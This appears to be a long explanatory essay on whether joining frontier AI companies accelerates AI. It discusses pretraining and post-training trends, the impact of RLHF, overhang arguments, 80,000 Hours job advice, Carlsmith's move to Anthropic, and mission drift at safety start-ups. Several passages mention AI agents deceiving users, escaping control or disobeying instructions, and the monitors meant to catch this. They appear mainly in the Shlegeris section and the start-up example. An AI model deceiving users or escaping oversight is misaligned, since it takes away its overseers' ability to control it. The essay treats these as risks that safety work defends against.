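A researcher's productivity relative to the average depends heavily on the kind of work. One of the 80,000 Hours advisers worried most about work on bottlenecks, particularly anything that makes it cheaper to train large models with a broad understanding of the world. This adviser thought most student projects and most academic research matter very little, and that keeping a result private can remove much of the harm.

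In 2024, 80,000 Hours thought that larger training runs sped AI up most, and that better model designs, other improvements in algorithms and better data might also play substantial roles. It thought post-training, the work done on a model after the first and largest stage of training, mattered less, though it noted that post-training makes better products, which attract investment. This was a common view at the time, but within about a year it looked mistaken.

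The first stage, pretraining, teaches a model to predict text. Its loss is a measure of how badly the model predicts text that it hasn't seen, so lower is better. Post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, then teaches the model to solve problems and follow instructions. On December 4, 2026, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and pointed out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning at all. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the post, gives Kaplan's figures for several OpenAI models, with scores from an index that combines many tests of ability:

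| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 predict text almost equally well, yet o3 is far more capable than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 has the best pretraining of the four but still scores below both o1 and o3. Most of the difference in capability must have come from what OpenAI did after pretraining.

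Other evidence supports this. According to *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on Epoch AI's index rose almost twice as fast from April 2024 as before. The change came roughly when companies turned to reinforcement learning and to models that reason at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three of four measures. On the fourth, models had only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setup that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on.

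This could have been a one-off gain. A contributor to *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a LessWrong discussion from 2025, suggested that companies were scaling up reinforcement learning until it matched pretraining, and that by then the long-run trend would have moved forward by less than a year. But even a few months is very large by the standards of the adviser's calculation.

Data probably matters more to AI progress than people used to think. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls tenfold each year, as a best guess, with a plausible range from twofold to fiftyfold. Much of this fall probably comes from better data, including RL environments, rather than better algorithms. In one study, two changes produced most of the measured algorithmic gains, and the many other innovations it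 examined contributed very little. A typical algorithms researcher may therefore contribute almost nothing, while a very rare one contributes years of progress.

#### Pretraining speeds up again

Progress in pretraining then picked up again. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on its own code. METR, an independent organisation that measures what AI systems can do, analysed the figures. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) report that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

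OpenAI attributes the change mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation, though AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the earlier, flat part of the curve as a sign that almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training. He also passes on the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Zvi doubts this, but it's possible because OpenAI tested its models on a fairly small amount of text.

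A ranking of research areas therefore goes out of date quickly. Someone who joined a post-training team in 2024 because it seemed fairly harmless probably worked on the main source of progress for the next year or two.

#### Automating the research

Automating AI research could matter more than any of these, because it speeds up all of them. It's also the hardest to measure. In July, METR (2026) collected estimates that AI made researchers two to four times as productive, but warned that the estimates were self-reported. Anthropic had said that its model Mythos increased the amount of code the company merged eightfold, but nobody knows how to convert lines of code into research progress.

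METR later studied Anthropic from the inside. According to Zvi's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (1.3 to 3 times) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up was probably due to AI doing AI research.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, the user nostalgebraist doubts that explanation. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when its agents were too weak to help much, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Perhaps reinforcement learning (RL) gave Anthropic the same boost it had given OpenAI a year earlier. The dispute matters for choosing a project because, if METR is right, the people building research agents have accelerated AI most, whereas if nostalgebraist is right, much of the credit or blame belongs to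 people who build RL environments and train models in them.

### Human feedback, judged afterwards

The community's most careful attempt to judge one of its own safety projects this way is Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Christiano worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, and he defended it in this essay in early 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared.

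Christiano justified the work by arguing that researchers have to solve basic problems before they can make progress on harder ones, and that people learn more about how a method fails by building it. He guessed that his work on human feedback and early language models had put him among the 100 people who accelerated AI most in those years, but not among the top ten. He estimated the effect at a few tenths of a percent of the field's progress, or perhaps a few days. These figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

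Oliver Habryka thought this estimate was far too low. He said ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, which he compared to an extra $10 billion of investment in capability research. He credited training on human feedback with most of ChatGPT's success. Christiano replied that ChatGPT had succeeded because it was free, easy to use and built on a model whose abilities the public hadn't noticed yet. He thought that training on examples of good conversations would have worked about as well, and that somebody would have released something similar before long.

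A rough test of this came within weeks, when Microsoft released a chatbot, known as Sydney, that insulted and threatened its users. Habryka thought it was made with the next-best method and concluded that a company couldn't sell a chatbot without human feedback. Others answered that Microsoft had simply trained it badly. Nobody in the discussion knew exactly how Microsoft had trained it, so Sydney was weak evidence for either side.

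They found each other's views baffling at first, but got further by comparing numbers. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which made $10 billion only 2–5% of it. Christiano had assumed a much narrower definition of AI investment, and said he could probably agree with that. He estimated that OpenAI would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks by not releasing ChatGPT. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, four to eight times as long, partly because he thought the new money was three to five times as likely as ordinary AI spending to go towards general AI.

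The estimate of several weeks is for the effect of ChatGPT, and human feedback accounts for only part of that effect. Even so, a speedup of several weeks would be much larger than the few days Christiano had claimed for his own work.

Another critic argued that the work couldn't have been good. If others would have developed human feedback anyway, Christiano's work made no difference, and if they wouldn't have, it sped up AI and did harm. Christiano answered that the main effect of most research is to make something happen sooner, and that the harm has to be weighed against the benefits before anyone can call the total negative. That seems right, but if the work mainly made things happen sooner, that applies to its benefits as well as its harms. Habryka had noticed that some defenders called the work inevitable when they discussed its harms and important when they discussed its benefits.

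Christiano also conceded that the more advanced safety methods that build on human feedback only started working on models about 100 times larger than he had expected. Researchers could therefore have waited and lost less than he had thought. He thought the best argument against the safety community's record was that it had helped train language models at all, more than that it had worked on human feedback.

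His estimate of a few days looks too low for the effect of human feedback on the whole field, though it seems reasonable for his own part in it. It is still unclear whether the work was net positive, because nobody in the exchange quantified the safety gained.

### Whether delay stores up faster progress

The calculation so far assumes that speeding AI up by a day now makes transformative AI arrive a day earlier. Christiano thinks slower progress later would cancel most of that day. Conversely, if people hold back AI research, computers keep improving and investors have more money left to spend, so research moves faster once it resumes. Members call this stored-up potential an overhang.

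Suppose AI research runs at half speed for two years and so falls a year behind. If faster progress later makes up 80% of that year, transformative AI arrives only about ten weeks late. The catch-up may also happen when systems are close to dangerous and people most need months to study them. Christiano would rather see the decisive training run cost $10 billion than $1 billion, since companies already spending $10 billion can't suddenly increase their spending tenfold.

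OpenAI's loss curve may show a real overhang. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and computing power at once. If that's right, the sevenfold jump is roughly what an overhang should look like. The example is imperfect because OpenAI's models kept improving through post-training during those two years.

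A commenter on Christiano's post gave the simplest reply, that it would be better to slow down and also decide not to rush afterwards. That would work if governments or companies could agree on it, but it doesn't help one researcher deciding whether to turn down a job.

Another of the 80,000 Hours advisers gives a stronger reply, which is that some safety problems take a long time to solve, so the years before advanced AI still matter even if progress is faster once it arrives. Suppose a problem takes 20 years to solve without advanced AI to study and 10 years with it, and humanity survives for five years after advanced AI arrives. Those five years are enough to solve half of the problem. The other half takes ten years of work beforehand, and each year by which advanced AI is brought forward removes one of those ten.

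The assumption that computing power grows regardless is also doubtful, because AI companies now pay for much of the expansion. If they earned less, chip makers would probably build less. The assumption was plausible when most chips went into phones and games consoles. An overhang still seems likely after a short pause, when the chips already exist, but much less likely after years of weak demand.

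So it's reasonable to count a day of acceleration as somewhat less than a day, perhaps half, but hard to justify counting it as nothing.

### How far apart honest estimates can be

Suppose two advisers assess the same researcher, who is clearly good and has an offer from a frontier company. Neither of their invented sets of guesses is silly:

| Input | Less worried adviser | More worried adviser | Ratio |
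|---|---|---|---|
| People who share the field's progress | 12,000 | 3,000 | 4 |
| Productivity compared with the average | 10 times | 50 times | 5 |
| Part that nobody else would have done | 5% | 50% | 10 |
| Acceleration from a year's work | 22 minutes | 3 days | 200 |

Replaceability accounts for the largest part of the gap and is the hardest input to check. The estimate of the number of researchers is the easiest to improve with better data, but it matters least. The range is even wider for a founder, because one adviser may think the company has no chance of changing the field and another may give it a 5% chance.

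How bad it is for AI to arrive a day earlier affects whether a project does harm or good, as well as how much. One of the 80,000 Hours advisers lists effects in both directions. Earlier AI leaves less time for alignment research and for careful people to reach senior positions, but it may also mean that fewer companies are competing when it arrives. Someone who gives more weight to the diseases that AI could cure might count each day gained as a benefit, and so treat the more worried adviser's estimate of three days as a reason to take the job.

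People who agree that a lost day is harmful don't need a precise number. As a rule of thumb, 80,000 Hours suggests avoiding work that has speeding up transformative AI as one of its main effects, for as long as nobody knows how to build it safely. It allows exceptions for work that probably reduces risk by more than it adds, and the calculation is most useful for testing whether a project is such an exception. Others in the community allow no exceptions until there is a plan for making AI safe.

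## Judging a job at a frontier AI company

Anyone who allows exceptions to the rule against speeding up AI needs a way to tell whether a particular job offer qualifies. 80,000 Hours looks first at what the role does, then at how responsible the company is, and then at the person with the offer. Its overall recommendation is "it's complicated". It thinks a job at a frontier company is the best available option for some of its readers, and that some of these jobs could be extremely harmful.

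### What the role does

Most jobs at a frontier company help it succeed and therefore speed up AI. Among these jobs, 80,000 Hours includes research and engineering that make models more powerful, as well as product, design, marketing, communications, fundraising, sales, HR and operations. Revenue from sales, for example, helps pay for the next model. 80,000 Hours advises against all these jobs unless the person trusts the company's leadership and structure enough to "feel awesome" about helping it.

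The jobs it recommends deal directly with ways a catastrophe could happen. They include alignment and interpretability research, some policy work, setting and applying the company's rules for releasing models, and information security, which protects the models from theft. Someone in one of these jobs can reduce risk even if the company as a whole increases it.

You can't tell from a job's title which group it belongs to. 80,000 Hours guesses that an operations job can be helpful if it improves how a safety team works with the rest of the company. But an alignment job may mostly involve making a product do what customers want. 80,000 Hours accepts that alignment research often speeds up AI. It guesses that much of this research still reduces risk overall, but says people disagree strongly about which research does.

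It also allows helping an unusually responsible company move faster, if this keeps less careful projects from entering the field. That exception could cover almost any job at such a company, so a person who relies on it needs to be right that the company is unusually responsible.

Some people consider a slightly harmful job because it would teach them skills they could later use for safety. 80,000 Hours is wary of this argument, since people can use it to justify unethical actions, and recommends trying hard to learn the skills elsewhere. It doesn't rule the argument out, because nearly every job carries some risk of harm. The argument gets weaker as transformative AI gets closer, since there are fewer years left to use the skills.

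### How responsible the company is

The company's character matters more for some jobs than others. 80,000 Hours guesses that protecting a powerful model from theft is good however careless the company is, but that doing communications for a careless company is not.

As a minimum, it prefers companies that acknowledge catastrophic risk and have teams working on it. In 2024 this favoured OpenAI, Anthropic and, to some extent, Google DeepMind over Meta. It also recommends giving more weight to what a company spends and which deals it signs than to what it announces. Employees will mostly be honest when they describe the good their company does, but people who doubted it were less likely to join or stay.

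A company's announcements aren't enough to judge a job there. OpenAI publicly promised 20% of its computing power to its "superalignment" team, which was working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In spring 2024 several senior safety staff resigned, citing a lack of support, and the team had reportedly not received the promised computing power. OpenAI then dissolved the team. An applicant in 2023 would have learned more from asking the team how much computing power it had used that month than from the promise.

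Another question is when the company would stop. A commenter on a post about joining Anthropic quotes an interview in which Holden Karnofsky, the former head of Open Philanthropy, gave his personal answer. He would stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of aiming to. If nobody could tell what its aims were, his decision would depend on whether stopping would persuade governments and other companies to act, or just make people laugh. That's reasonable, but a company that reasons this way will probably carry on in unclear cases whenever it expects its competitors to.

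### Whether the person can resist pressure and leave

80,000 Hours thinks these jobs suit people who understand the risks very well, question the effects of their own work and are less sensitive than average to money and social pressure. People who take them should also be financially and psychologically able to leave. In the 2023 version of this advice, 80,000 Hours suggested having enough savings to live on for 6–12 months.

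People can easily check their savings, but hardly anybody thinks of themselves as easily swayed, so past behaviour is probably a better guide to that than self-assessment. Someone who has already left a good job on principle, or argued against a popular plan at work, has at least some evidence that they aren't easily swayed.

### What the advice is based on

80,000 Hours bases this advice partly on three surveys of people it regards as experts, but links to a write-up of only one. For that survey, it chose 22 people it thought were especially well informed and knew disagreed with one another. It asked them whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should be open to jobs that make AI more capable. Eleven replied, and 80,000 Hours published their answers in full but anonymously.

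On a rough count, five of the eleven experts lean towards being open to such jobs, four lean against, and two say it depends heavily on the work or the precautions. One of the five says the skills junior staff gain at AI companies probably outweigh the harm they add. Another thinks what matters most is whether the leading companies can trust one another enough to agree on rules. This expert would accept someone taking a capability job if that person could lower, by one percentage point, one company's estimate of the chance that a rival will betray it, but thinks a tenth of a point might be too little.

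At the other extreme, an expert says there is no plan for preventing AI from destroying the world, and that nobody should publish advances or make AI companies look profitable. Even this expert would accept a job at a company that keeps its research private and stays behind the frontier.

The survey shows that informed people disagreed, but eleven answers from a hand-picked group can't show how common each view is. The question was about capability work in general, so the answers are less relevant to safety jobs. Anonymity let the experts speak freely, but readers can't tell which of them worked for the companies concerned. 80,000 Hours discloses a possible conflict of its own, since Karnofsky co-founded its largest funder and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

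### How the advice has changed

80,000 Hours first published the guide in June 2023 and rewrote much of it in August 2024. Both versions conclude that it's complicated, but the second is considerably more cautious:

| | June 2023 | August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert surveys | Two | Three |
| Jobs to avoid without great trust in the company | Making the training of very large models more efficient; marketing, commercialisation and fundraising | The vast majority of jobs, including HR, design and operations |
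| Changing the company from inside | One of three main benefits | A bonus, but not a big reason to join |
| Choice of company | No firm view among OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Specific doubts about OpenAI |

In September 2026 the guide was still mostly the 2024 text. It lists the leading companies as of summer 2024 and includes the outdated view that post-training matters less. Its questions are still useful, but applicants will need newer facts.

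The job board, where 80,000 Hours lists vacancies it thinks are promising, has changed more. In early 2024 Benjamin Hilton, who wrote the original guide, defended listing jobs at frontier companies, arguing that even non-safety jobs there could be the best career step for some readers. That July, Raemon (2024) argued in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* that OpenAI had broken its promises and shouldn't get free recruitment from the community. Conor Barnes, who runs the board, replied that he too had lost confidence in OpenAI. By then, the only OpenAI jobs on the board were in information security and direct safety work. The board has since adopted a policy of listing no capability jobs at any frontier company.

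Raemon replied that a company can call almost any job "alignment". He looked at one of the listed OpenAI jobs and estimated a 60% chance that it was more of a capability job. Barnes said he would stop listing a team if it published no relevant safety research within about a year, or if it changed its stated goal to emphasize safety less. Applicants can use the same tests, though a published paper doesn't show that the company acted on it.

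According to 80,000 Hours, a listing on its job board in June 2026 endorsed the role, not the organisation. Its staff normally look at each vacancy from a familiar organisation for less than a minute, so a listing is only a reason to investigate the job further. 80,000 Hours thinks it almost never makes sense to take a job that directly causes a lot of harm for the sake of a greater good. It thinks a harmless job at a harmful organisation can be worth taking if it is significantly better than the alternatives, but in a close case it would choose an organisation that does good overall.

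In July 2026, the manager of 80,000 Hours' job board announced in *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* that it would stop listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. The manager thought AI had advanced so fast that the situation needed "all hands on deck". Few users will notice, since about 88% had clicked only or mostly on jobs relevant to transformative AI. The announcement pushes experienced people towards AI, but it contains no argument that more of them should join frontier companies.

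### The case against taking even a safety job

*Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* (Ellen, 2024) argues that safety researchers shouldn't work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. One reason is what critics call safety-washing. Employing respected safety researchers makes a company look responsible, which helps it recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and sell to customers. The researchers can therefore speed up AI even if they don't work on the company's products.

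Ellen also thinks the research helps the company directly, because techniques for inspecting and aligning models make them easier to sell, and a study of a dangerous ability can give colleagues ideas for building it. Ellen further claims that as engineers make models larger and connect them to more of the outside world, the ways they can go wrong multiply faster than anyone can invent general methods of containing them. If that is right, no amount of safety research at these companies will catch up, but this claim is Ellen's most contested, and the post gives little argument for it.

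Other opponents add that very little of the companies' effort goes into the hard parts of alignment, and that safety work mostly makes it easier to justify building the next model. They don't think new staff can change this, because junior employees have no say over strategy and the most reckless competitor sets the pace. They also doubt that the job is worth taking for the experience, since anyone good enough to be hired as a researcher at a frontier company could probably do good research elsewhere.

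One commenter replied to Ellen that if a safety-minded person turns down a job at a frontier AI company, someone less skilled and less worried will take it, and that the company will still look responsible while its staff care less about safety. Someone else had asked Ellen why it would be worse for an effective altruist to take such a job than for anyone else. Ellen answered that treating this only as an individual decision is limiting, and that if 80,000 Hours and similar organisations all stopped recommending these jobs, the whole community would notice something was wrong.

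Both have a point, and which one matters more depends on who is choosing. A junior researcher adds almost nothing to a company's credibility, so safety-washing is a weak reason for them to refuse a job there. It's a much stronger reason for a well-known critic of AI companies, because outsiders will notice if they join, and for a job board that thousands of people trust. Barnes acknowledged to Raemon that listing jobs might imply an endorsement even though the board says otherwise.

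Safety staff may also come to think like their colleagues. One expert surveyed by 80,000 Hours imagines someone who joins a company to learn, makes friends with AI researchers and comes to admire what they build. Eventually this person agrees that the risk is overblown, without hearing any argument that would have convinced them at the start. Another expert says people at AI companies tend to think, or come to think, that alignment will be fairly easy, and suspects that this is largely due to motivated reasoning and conformity. But some of them may have changed their minds because they learned something, and outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right. The second expert would like alignment researchers to spend some years inside these companies and some outside.

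### The case for having some people inside

The companies have the most advanced models and the computers to run experiments on them, so their safety researchers can study systems that outsiders can't. The researchers can also work with the people who will have to use their methods. 80,000 Hours also thinks a company can influence its rivals. Anthropic published a policy in 2023 that tied stronger precautions to more dangerous models, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind introduced similar policies within about a year. This is decent evidence that a company can influence its rivals' written policies, but weaker evidence that it can change how they act.

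In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris (2025) argues that safety staff can do good even at an irresponsible company. Shlegeris works at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems from doing harm even if they try to. The essay describes an imaginary company that is in a great hurry and talks about AI risk, but where only ten employees take the risk seriously. Those ten can collect evidence of danger, do alignment research, or add safety measures that make it harder for an AI to escape.

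Their measures have to use little computing power, because Shlegeris imagines them having about 3% of the company's total. The measures also can't make other people's work harder, because the company will drop any that do. Shlegeris thinks that ten thoughtful people could still reduce the risk substantially, especially if researchers elsewhere design methods for them that need little computing power.

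A commenter with experience at Google doubted both assumptions. Ten people are 1% of a research staff of 1,000, but a team whose work the company doesn't value might get only 0.3% of the computing power. The commenter thought even 0.3% was enough for useful work. The main objection was that almost every useful safety measure affects other people's work. The commenter later allowed one partial exception, checking records of the company's own AI use after the fact. Someone else pointed out that companies might learn that people worried about AI takeover cause trouble, and stop hiring them.

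Shlegeris conceded that at least some of the ten would need unusual drive and political skill, so the argument supports sending a group that includes such people rather than ten safety researchers chosen at random.

The essay also seems to conflict with 80,000 Hours' advice to choose a responsible company. In the comments, Shlegeris says that Anthropic already has many people who will try to put reasonable safety measures in place, so one more adds much less there than at a company with hardly any. But a careless company is more likely to ignore its safety staff or give them other work. Someone who builds monitoring tools and can get them adopted may do the most good at a careless company, while someone who needs the leadership to listen should probably go to a responsible one.

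Some people would join to raise the alarm if they saw something terrible. This is hard to plan for, because companies may show their most dangerous work only to senior staff, and an employee who speaks out will probably lose access afterwards. The evidence may also be ambiguous, and an employee can spend years waiting for proof that would convince outsiders without ever getting it.

### Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic

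Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, where he led a team studying how transformative AI might go. In November 2025 he left to help Anthropic write the document describing the character and behavior it wants its AI model, Claude, to have. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) explains why he took the job and why he thinks a wiser world wouldn't let Anthropic build superintelligence given what people know now.

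He puts the chance that the technology destroys humanity's entire future at 10% or more, and says Anthropic could play an important part in that. He doesn't think any company has an adequate plan, or that the medical and economic benefits justify the risk. He thinks the only good reason to try to build superintelligence is that someone else otherwise would. He would prefer a global agreement that nobody builds it until people understand much better how to do so safely.

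He still thinks Anthropic is probably net positive, because it can do useful things such as publishing safety research and supporting regulation, and because he feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. But he cautions that imagining this also means considering what all of Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. Some might be strengthening the safety teams of other companies or governments.

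Carlsmith's decision depends mainly on whether his own work at Anthropic would do good, not on this judgement. He knows people who do good work at institutions that he thinks are much more likely to be harmful. Some people think the priority should be to restrain AI development from outside. He replies that even a long pause only provides time, and somebody has to use that time to learn how to make AI safe.

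He raises the obvious objection to this job himself. Most of the danger probably comes from AI systems that disobey their instructions, and better instructions don't help with that. He replies that a system could also cause a disaster by following badly written instructions, and that the instructions affect other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power. He also thinks the work suits his background unusually well.

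One critic thought the essay read like a full justification for *not* working at Anthropic, and suggested Carlsmith could do more good as a lobbyist or diplomat working for a treaty. Sixteen readers voted to disagree with this comment and three to agree. The suggestion is hard to assess because Carlsmith chose not to explain how he compared Anthropic with his other options. He says this comparison is a large part of his uncertainty, and a better opportunity elsewhere is the most likely reason he would leave.

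His preparations are easier for others to copy. He plans to arrange his finances so that he can comfortably leave, and he agreed with Anthropic in advance on what he could publish. Anthropic has to approve what he writes about his work there, but he can write freely about everything else, including AI, as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. If he can't do roughly the public writing he wants to, he'll treat that as a strong reason to leave.

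#### His shares

Carlsmith also accepted shares in Anthropic. A commenter on his post objected that someone who helps judge whether Claude is safe shouldn't stand to lose a fortune if they find that it isn't. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real, but decided to keep the shares for now and think about it further. He wanted money to donate, but also for his own freedom, to help his family and perhaps to have children.

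An Anthropic employee in the same discussion couldn't remember ever thinking about the value of their shares when arguing for something that would cost the company money. Another commenter replied that people don't notice everything that influences them. The employee accepted this, but thought friends, status and a stable job were much stronger influences than the shares.

Giving the shares away doesn't fully solve the problem, because an employee who cares a great deal about the charities still has a strong reason to want the company to succeed. According to another employee, Anthropic matches donations by fairly early staff three to one, on up to half their shares, and donations by later staff one to one, on up to a quarter. An early employee with $4 million in shares who pledges half would therefore send $8 million to charity. If the share price halved, the charities would lose $4 million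 and the employee would lose $1 million.

### What goes wrong after joining

People who seek safety jobs can end up doing other work. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging applicants for safety jobs to try out for other roles, and it tells employees to act if their work no longer has the effect they wanted. This is difficult when the change is gradual. A researcher might spend a week helping with one product launch, then help with every launch for a year, by which point their job has probably changed.

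Leaving can also get harder. Frontier companies often structure pay to reward people for staying, at least for the first few years, and some employees stay longer than they think they should. Moving to a more expensive home because of the new salary makes this worse. 80,000 Hours recommends keeping enough money, and enough friends outside the company, to be able to change jobs. If everyone an employee talks to depends on the company's success, nobody is likely to suggest leaving.

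One of the experts surveyed by 80,000 Hours suggests spending at least 95% of working time doing the job well and the rest asking questions and objecting. This advice makes sense because managers listen more to good employees, but it also gives people a reason to keep postponing their objections until the next promotion.

#### Promises not to criticise

Until May 2024, OpenAI pressured departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, which are promises not to criticise a company. Those who refused risked losing their shares. The agreements also barred people from revealing that they had signed one. OpenAI ended the practice after a public outcry. Carlsmith notes that Anthropic also used to have secret non-disparagement agreements, but that it has stopped using them and no longer enforces the old ones.

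By silencing former staff, the agreements also misled applicants. Raemon argues that people who left OpenAI in the first wave were probably under such agreements, so their lack of criticism was little evidence that they were satisfied. When 80,000 Hours wrote in June 2023 that the top companies seemed reasonably inclined towards safety, it couldn't have known how many former employees were unable to disagree. Applicants should therefore ask for the exit terms in writing before they accept, and ask former staff whether they are free to speak.

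#### People who left

After the outcry, more people publicly explained why they had left. Raemon reports that several people who left OpenAI in 2024 said they had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly when it came close to building general AI. Around the time Steven Adler announced his departure from OpenAI in January 2025, a commenter on Shlegeris's essay counted about six people who had strongly criticised the company's attitude to risk as they left. Those named in the comments included Adler, Miles Brundage, Richard Ngo and Rosie Campbell.

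Others in the thread disagreed about what had driven the departures. One doubted that Brundage's or Ngo's stated reasons included safety policies. A former employee said that distrust of OpenAI's leadership had been a significant factor, but its safety policies had not. This person wanted better security at OpenAI, but would have checked the existing measures and objected internally before leaving over security. They separated whether the company has the right policies from whether they trust its leaders, two questions that applicants tend to merge.

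Shlegeris had talked to many people who left AI companies because they thought their employer was too careless. Most hadn't criticised it publicly. They had mainly found the work very unpleasant and thought they could do better research elsewhere. Shlegeris usually advises such people to stay if the company has very few safety staff, though it depends on their skills. That advice is consistent with the essay, but it puts the greatest burden on people who are already unhappy, who may not do the careful political work that the ten insiders need to do.

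### One offer, worked through

Suppose a software engineer gets an offer from a frontier company's monitoring team, which watches the company's own AI agents for dangerous behaviour. The job pays $250,000 a year in cash and $300,000 a year in shares, but she gets no shares unless she stays for a year. She also has an offer of $170,000 from a government institute that tests models. The numbers in this example are invented.

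She starts with the role and asks what the team did last quarter. It spent 60% of its time on monitoring and 40% on making the agents more reliable for customers, which she counts as capability work. She then consults the two imaginary advisers from the previous section. One estimates that a year of capability work speeds up AI by 22 minutes, and the other estimates three days. She assumes that losing a year of preparation raises the chance of catastrophe by two percentage points, and guesses that a full year of monitoring by one engineer lowers that chance by 1 in 10,000.

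Much of this work would happen without her, so she has to lower her estimate of the benefit as well as the harm. The more worried adviser thinks half of it would happen anyway, and the less worried one thinks 95% would.

| Adviser | Product work | Risk she adds in a year | Risk she removes in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less worried | 40% | 1 in 3 million | 1 in 330,000 |
| More worried | 40% | 1 in 15,000 | 1 in 33,000 |
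| More worried | 10% | 1 in 61,000 | 1 in 22,000 |

The job is fine as it stands by the less worried adviser's numbers, but by the other adviser's it does more than twice as much harm as good unless she can reduce the product work. She asks for a 10% limit on that work, and the manager agrees in writing.

Next she looks at the company. The team has received the computing power it was promised. Two former members, who confirm that they are free to speak, tell her that the company once delayed a release on the team's advice and once cut testing short to beat a rival. This mixed record doesn't rule out the job, because monitoring is useful even at a fairly careless company. If the offer were for a communications job, she should turn it down.

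She spends $80,000 a year and has saved $30,000, enough to last four and a half months. Reaching the suggested 6–12 months would take savings of $40,000 to $80,000, so she decides to keep her old flat and save the difference. She plans as if the shares were worth nothing. She also arranges a monthly dinner with two friends who work on AI safety elsewhere and think she is making a mistake.

Finally, she compares the offers. Using the more worried adviser's numbers, she estimates that the company job with 10% product work would reduce risk by a net 1 in 35,000 a year. She guesses that she would reduce risk by 1 in 100,000 at the institute, with almost no harm to subtract. The company job looks nearly three times as good, which probably counts as significantly better, so she takes it. If her guess for the institute had been 1 in 40,000, the two would have been close and she should have chosen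 the institute.

Ten months later, her manager asks her to spend 40% of her time on the product again, just until the next launch. By the more worried adviser's estimates, the job would then do more harm than good, but leaving now would lose her $300,000 in shares. Before she started, she had told her two friends that she would leave if product work stayed above 10% for three months. She refuses the new work, asks to return to the original split and begins looking for another job in case her manager says no.

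## How the need for profit changes a safety project

The manager in that example needn't be careless. A launch is coming, customers are waiting, and the monitoring engineer knows better than anyone how the agents fail. The same pressure can gradually move a whole company's work away from its founders' purpose, which people in the community call mission drift.

### How drift happens

A hypothetical start-up with ten staff makes monitors that raise an alarm if an AI agent deceives its user. The founders want to catch the kind of deception that could one day lead to an AI takeover.

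Founders who build a monitor to catch deception by AI agents soon find that hardly anyone will pay for it. The founder who opened the thread *What Makes an AI Startup "Net Positive" for Safety?* had the same trouble, and thought that few areas of important safety work outside cybersecurity and testing had a big enough market. But businesses will pay to stop an agent from deleting a database, so the founders sell the monitor as a way to make agents reliable. Outsiders can notice this change when the founders tell grant-makers that the product addresses deception, but tell customers that it helps them get more work out of their agents.

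The start-up's best customers are AI companies, which run the most agents and have the most money. One of them soon provides 60% of its revenue. That company asks for a report on why each agent failed, so that it can train its next model to fail less often. The monitor now helps make models more capable. A LessWrong commenter who was thinking about building safety monitors suggested a good test for this step, which is to ask whether the capability team of an AI company that didn't care about safety could have built the same thing.

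Next the start-up raises $20 million from venture investors, who value it at $100 million. Such investors expect most of their companies to fail, so they want each one to have some chance of growing at least tenfold in value. A tool for catching rare deception will probably never be worth $1 billion, but a tool that makes agents work might be. The sign that growth has become the goal is that the board reviews the sales figures every month but hasn't asked for a year how much deception the monitor catches.

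With the money, the founders hire 20 people, nearly all to sell or improve the product. Six of the 30 staff still research deception. Nobody has decided to drop that research, but when the founders ask what to build next, the other 24 have a reason to suggest more of what sells. Anyone can spot this step early by reading the job adverts.

Eventually the founders change their minds about what helps. They used to say that hidden deception was the main danger, but now they say that reliability is most of safety, or that a company without revenue has no influence. Either could be true, but it's suspicious when a change of view follows a change in the business and suits it. Sometimes the change appears in writing. By 2024, for example, OpenAI had removed the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI deception-testing group Apollo Research, has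 said he is somewhat afraid of how easy it is to rationalise each of these decisions at the time.

A company can stop at any of these points. If it sells its monitor to hundreds of banks, for instance, no single AI company has much say over the product. Before raising money, founders can also write down what they would count as drift and give the list to a friend who will read it back to them.

### The case for starting safety companies anyway

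Some people think the community should accept this risk. In March 2026 BlueDot Impact, the organisation that runs introductory courses, published *AI Safety Needs Startups*, by Lysander Mawby and Josh Landes. They begin by conceding that markets are terrible at pricing safety. They nonetheless think companies may be the best way to get safety tools into wide use. (Both have an interest in this, since Mawby is building a safety company and Landes helped to start BlueDot's programme for founders.)

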